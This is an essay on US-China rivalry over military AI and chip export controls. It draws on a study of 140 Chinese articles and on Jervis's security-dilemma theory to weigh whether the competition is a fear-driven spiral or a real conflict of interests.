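*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles, provides the best systematic evidence of how Chinese specialists read American AI policy. The researchers searched China's largest academic database for titles containing the Chinese words for both "intelligent" and "military." The articles appeared between 1988 and 2022, and most of their authors worked for military institutes, universities or companies.

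Ninety of the articles mentioned the United States, and they named it more often than all other countries combined. The writers worried that American AI would widen the military gap, and they recommended adopting American ideas to close it. Most wanted to catch up with the United States rather than overtake it, while Americans in the same years were warning that China was winning.

The most cited article was about AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and its possible military uses. Hu Xiaofeng of the Chinese military's National Defense University, who co-wrote it, wrote elsewhere that a military that falls behind in mechanization or information technology can still catch up, but warned that with AI, "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up." He was expressing the fear of a decisive American lead, though as a professor and not as one of China's leaders.

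Other writers urged caution. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned that adopting AI hastily could cause "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" in the Chinese military. The study found few such warnings, but people who write about military AI are usually enthusiasts, and many of the writers it covered worked for organizations that would benefit from more spending on it. They could use American progress to argue for that spending whether or not they were really afraid of it.

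The articles are also all public, and the period covered ends in 2022, the year the chip controls began. They are therefore good evidence that Chinese specialists felt threatened by American AI before the controls, but they reveal little about what the controls changed.

### Why defensive intent is hard to show with AI

In *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978), Jervis argued that states have less to fear from each other when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. A border fortress, for example, can't invade a neighbor. Little in AI is as clearly defensive. Civilian and military projects use the same chips, and a model that finds flaws in a country's own power grid can also find them in a rival's.

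Kot argues that a country's politics can make this problem worse. If the state can easily command private companies, or if civilian and military industries work closely together, foreigners have more reason to expect that civilian technology will reach the military. In the 1990s, Washington approved exports to China for civilian uses and blocked those that would directly help its military. As Xi Jinping tied companies more closely to national security, American officials came to think they could no longer tell civilian uses from military ones, and they moved toward restrictions on the whole country.

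This explanation makes the American controls look more like a response to missing information than a psychological error. But Kot studied only one country, and China was also growing stronger when the shift happened. A more powerful China might have faced tighter controls even if its civilian and military industries had stayed separate.

The controls also make Chinese intentions harder to read. According to Kydd, a weak state can show it is peaceful by choosing not to build. Beijing might send such a signal by declining to gather its chips for one enormous training run. But the controls help keep China short of chips, so Washington can't tell whether Beijing is holding back by choice or for lack of chips.

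Other signals have a similar problem. A tour of a civilian laboratory would reveal little, so a hostile government could offer one too. Letting foreign inspectors into the largest data centers would be more convincing, but even a peaceful government might refuse for fear that they would steal its secrets. A useful offer would have to reveal more than the tour while putting fewer secrets at risk than the inspections.

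### A spiral or a real conflict?

Two states can also become hostile because they want incompatible things, a possibility Jervis considered in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001). If they are instead caught in a pure security dilemma, both should regret the conflict, look for ways to calm it and pass up gains that their safety doesn't require. Their behavior alone rarely shows which explanation is right, because the same hostile act can come from greed or fear.

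Historical archives don't always show whether a state's aims were aggressive or defensive. In the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev at first seemed to have wanted only to protect Cuba and the Soviet Union. Later research indicated that he also wanted to put pressure on the West in Berlin, which makes him look aggressive. But Jervis thinks he wanted that pressure largely to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to protect East Germany, which makes his aims look defensive again.

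American chip controls can similarly look aggressive as trade policy but defensive if their purpose is to slow China's weapons development. Slowing that development could in turn help defend Taiwan or preserve American primacy in Asia.

The United States and China have a real conflict of interests over Taiwan. Beijing wants to rule the island, and in December 2025 the Trump administration announced a record $11 billion arms sale to Taiwan. A better understanding of each other's AI programs would not resolve that dispute. The two countries also compete for customers, and each wants the world to use its technology.

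Jervis also describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which neither side wants to expand but reassurance still can't make both feel safe. This happens, for example, if each feels secure only with the larger army. AI could produce the same situation if both governments came to believe that the side with the better AI could dominate the other. Each would then insist on being ahead, even if its intentions were peaceful. The belief that AI gives such dominance would then do more to cause the conflict than any misreading of the other side's character.

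Domestic motives also explain some of the measures. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people linked to the United States created and promoted nearly all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence. They note that much of the lobbying came from technology companies. If he is right, that part of the competition is more an American story than a two-sided spiral, though China might eventually act on it. The fear over military AI is more mutual, as the 140 articles show.

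A spiral should also make relations steadily worse, but U.S.-China relations have not worsened steadily. Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce in South Korea on October 30, 2025, and in May 2026 they told their representatives to set up talks on AI. Chip restrictions tightened again that fall. This record suggests that the two governments fear each other but also respond to companies, voters and the cost of a trade war, rather than always answering firmness with more firmness.

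The talks are weak evidence of good intentions, because a hostile government would probably agree to them too. *Qiushi*'s warning about runaway AI is also weak evidence, since publishing it committed Beijing to nothing. Sharing reports of serious AI accidents would be more convincing. Each government would have to reveal some of its weaknesses, but not give the other its models or chips.
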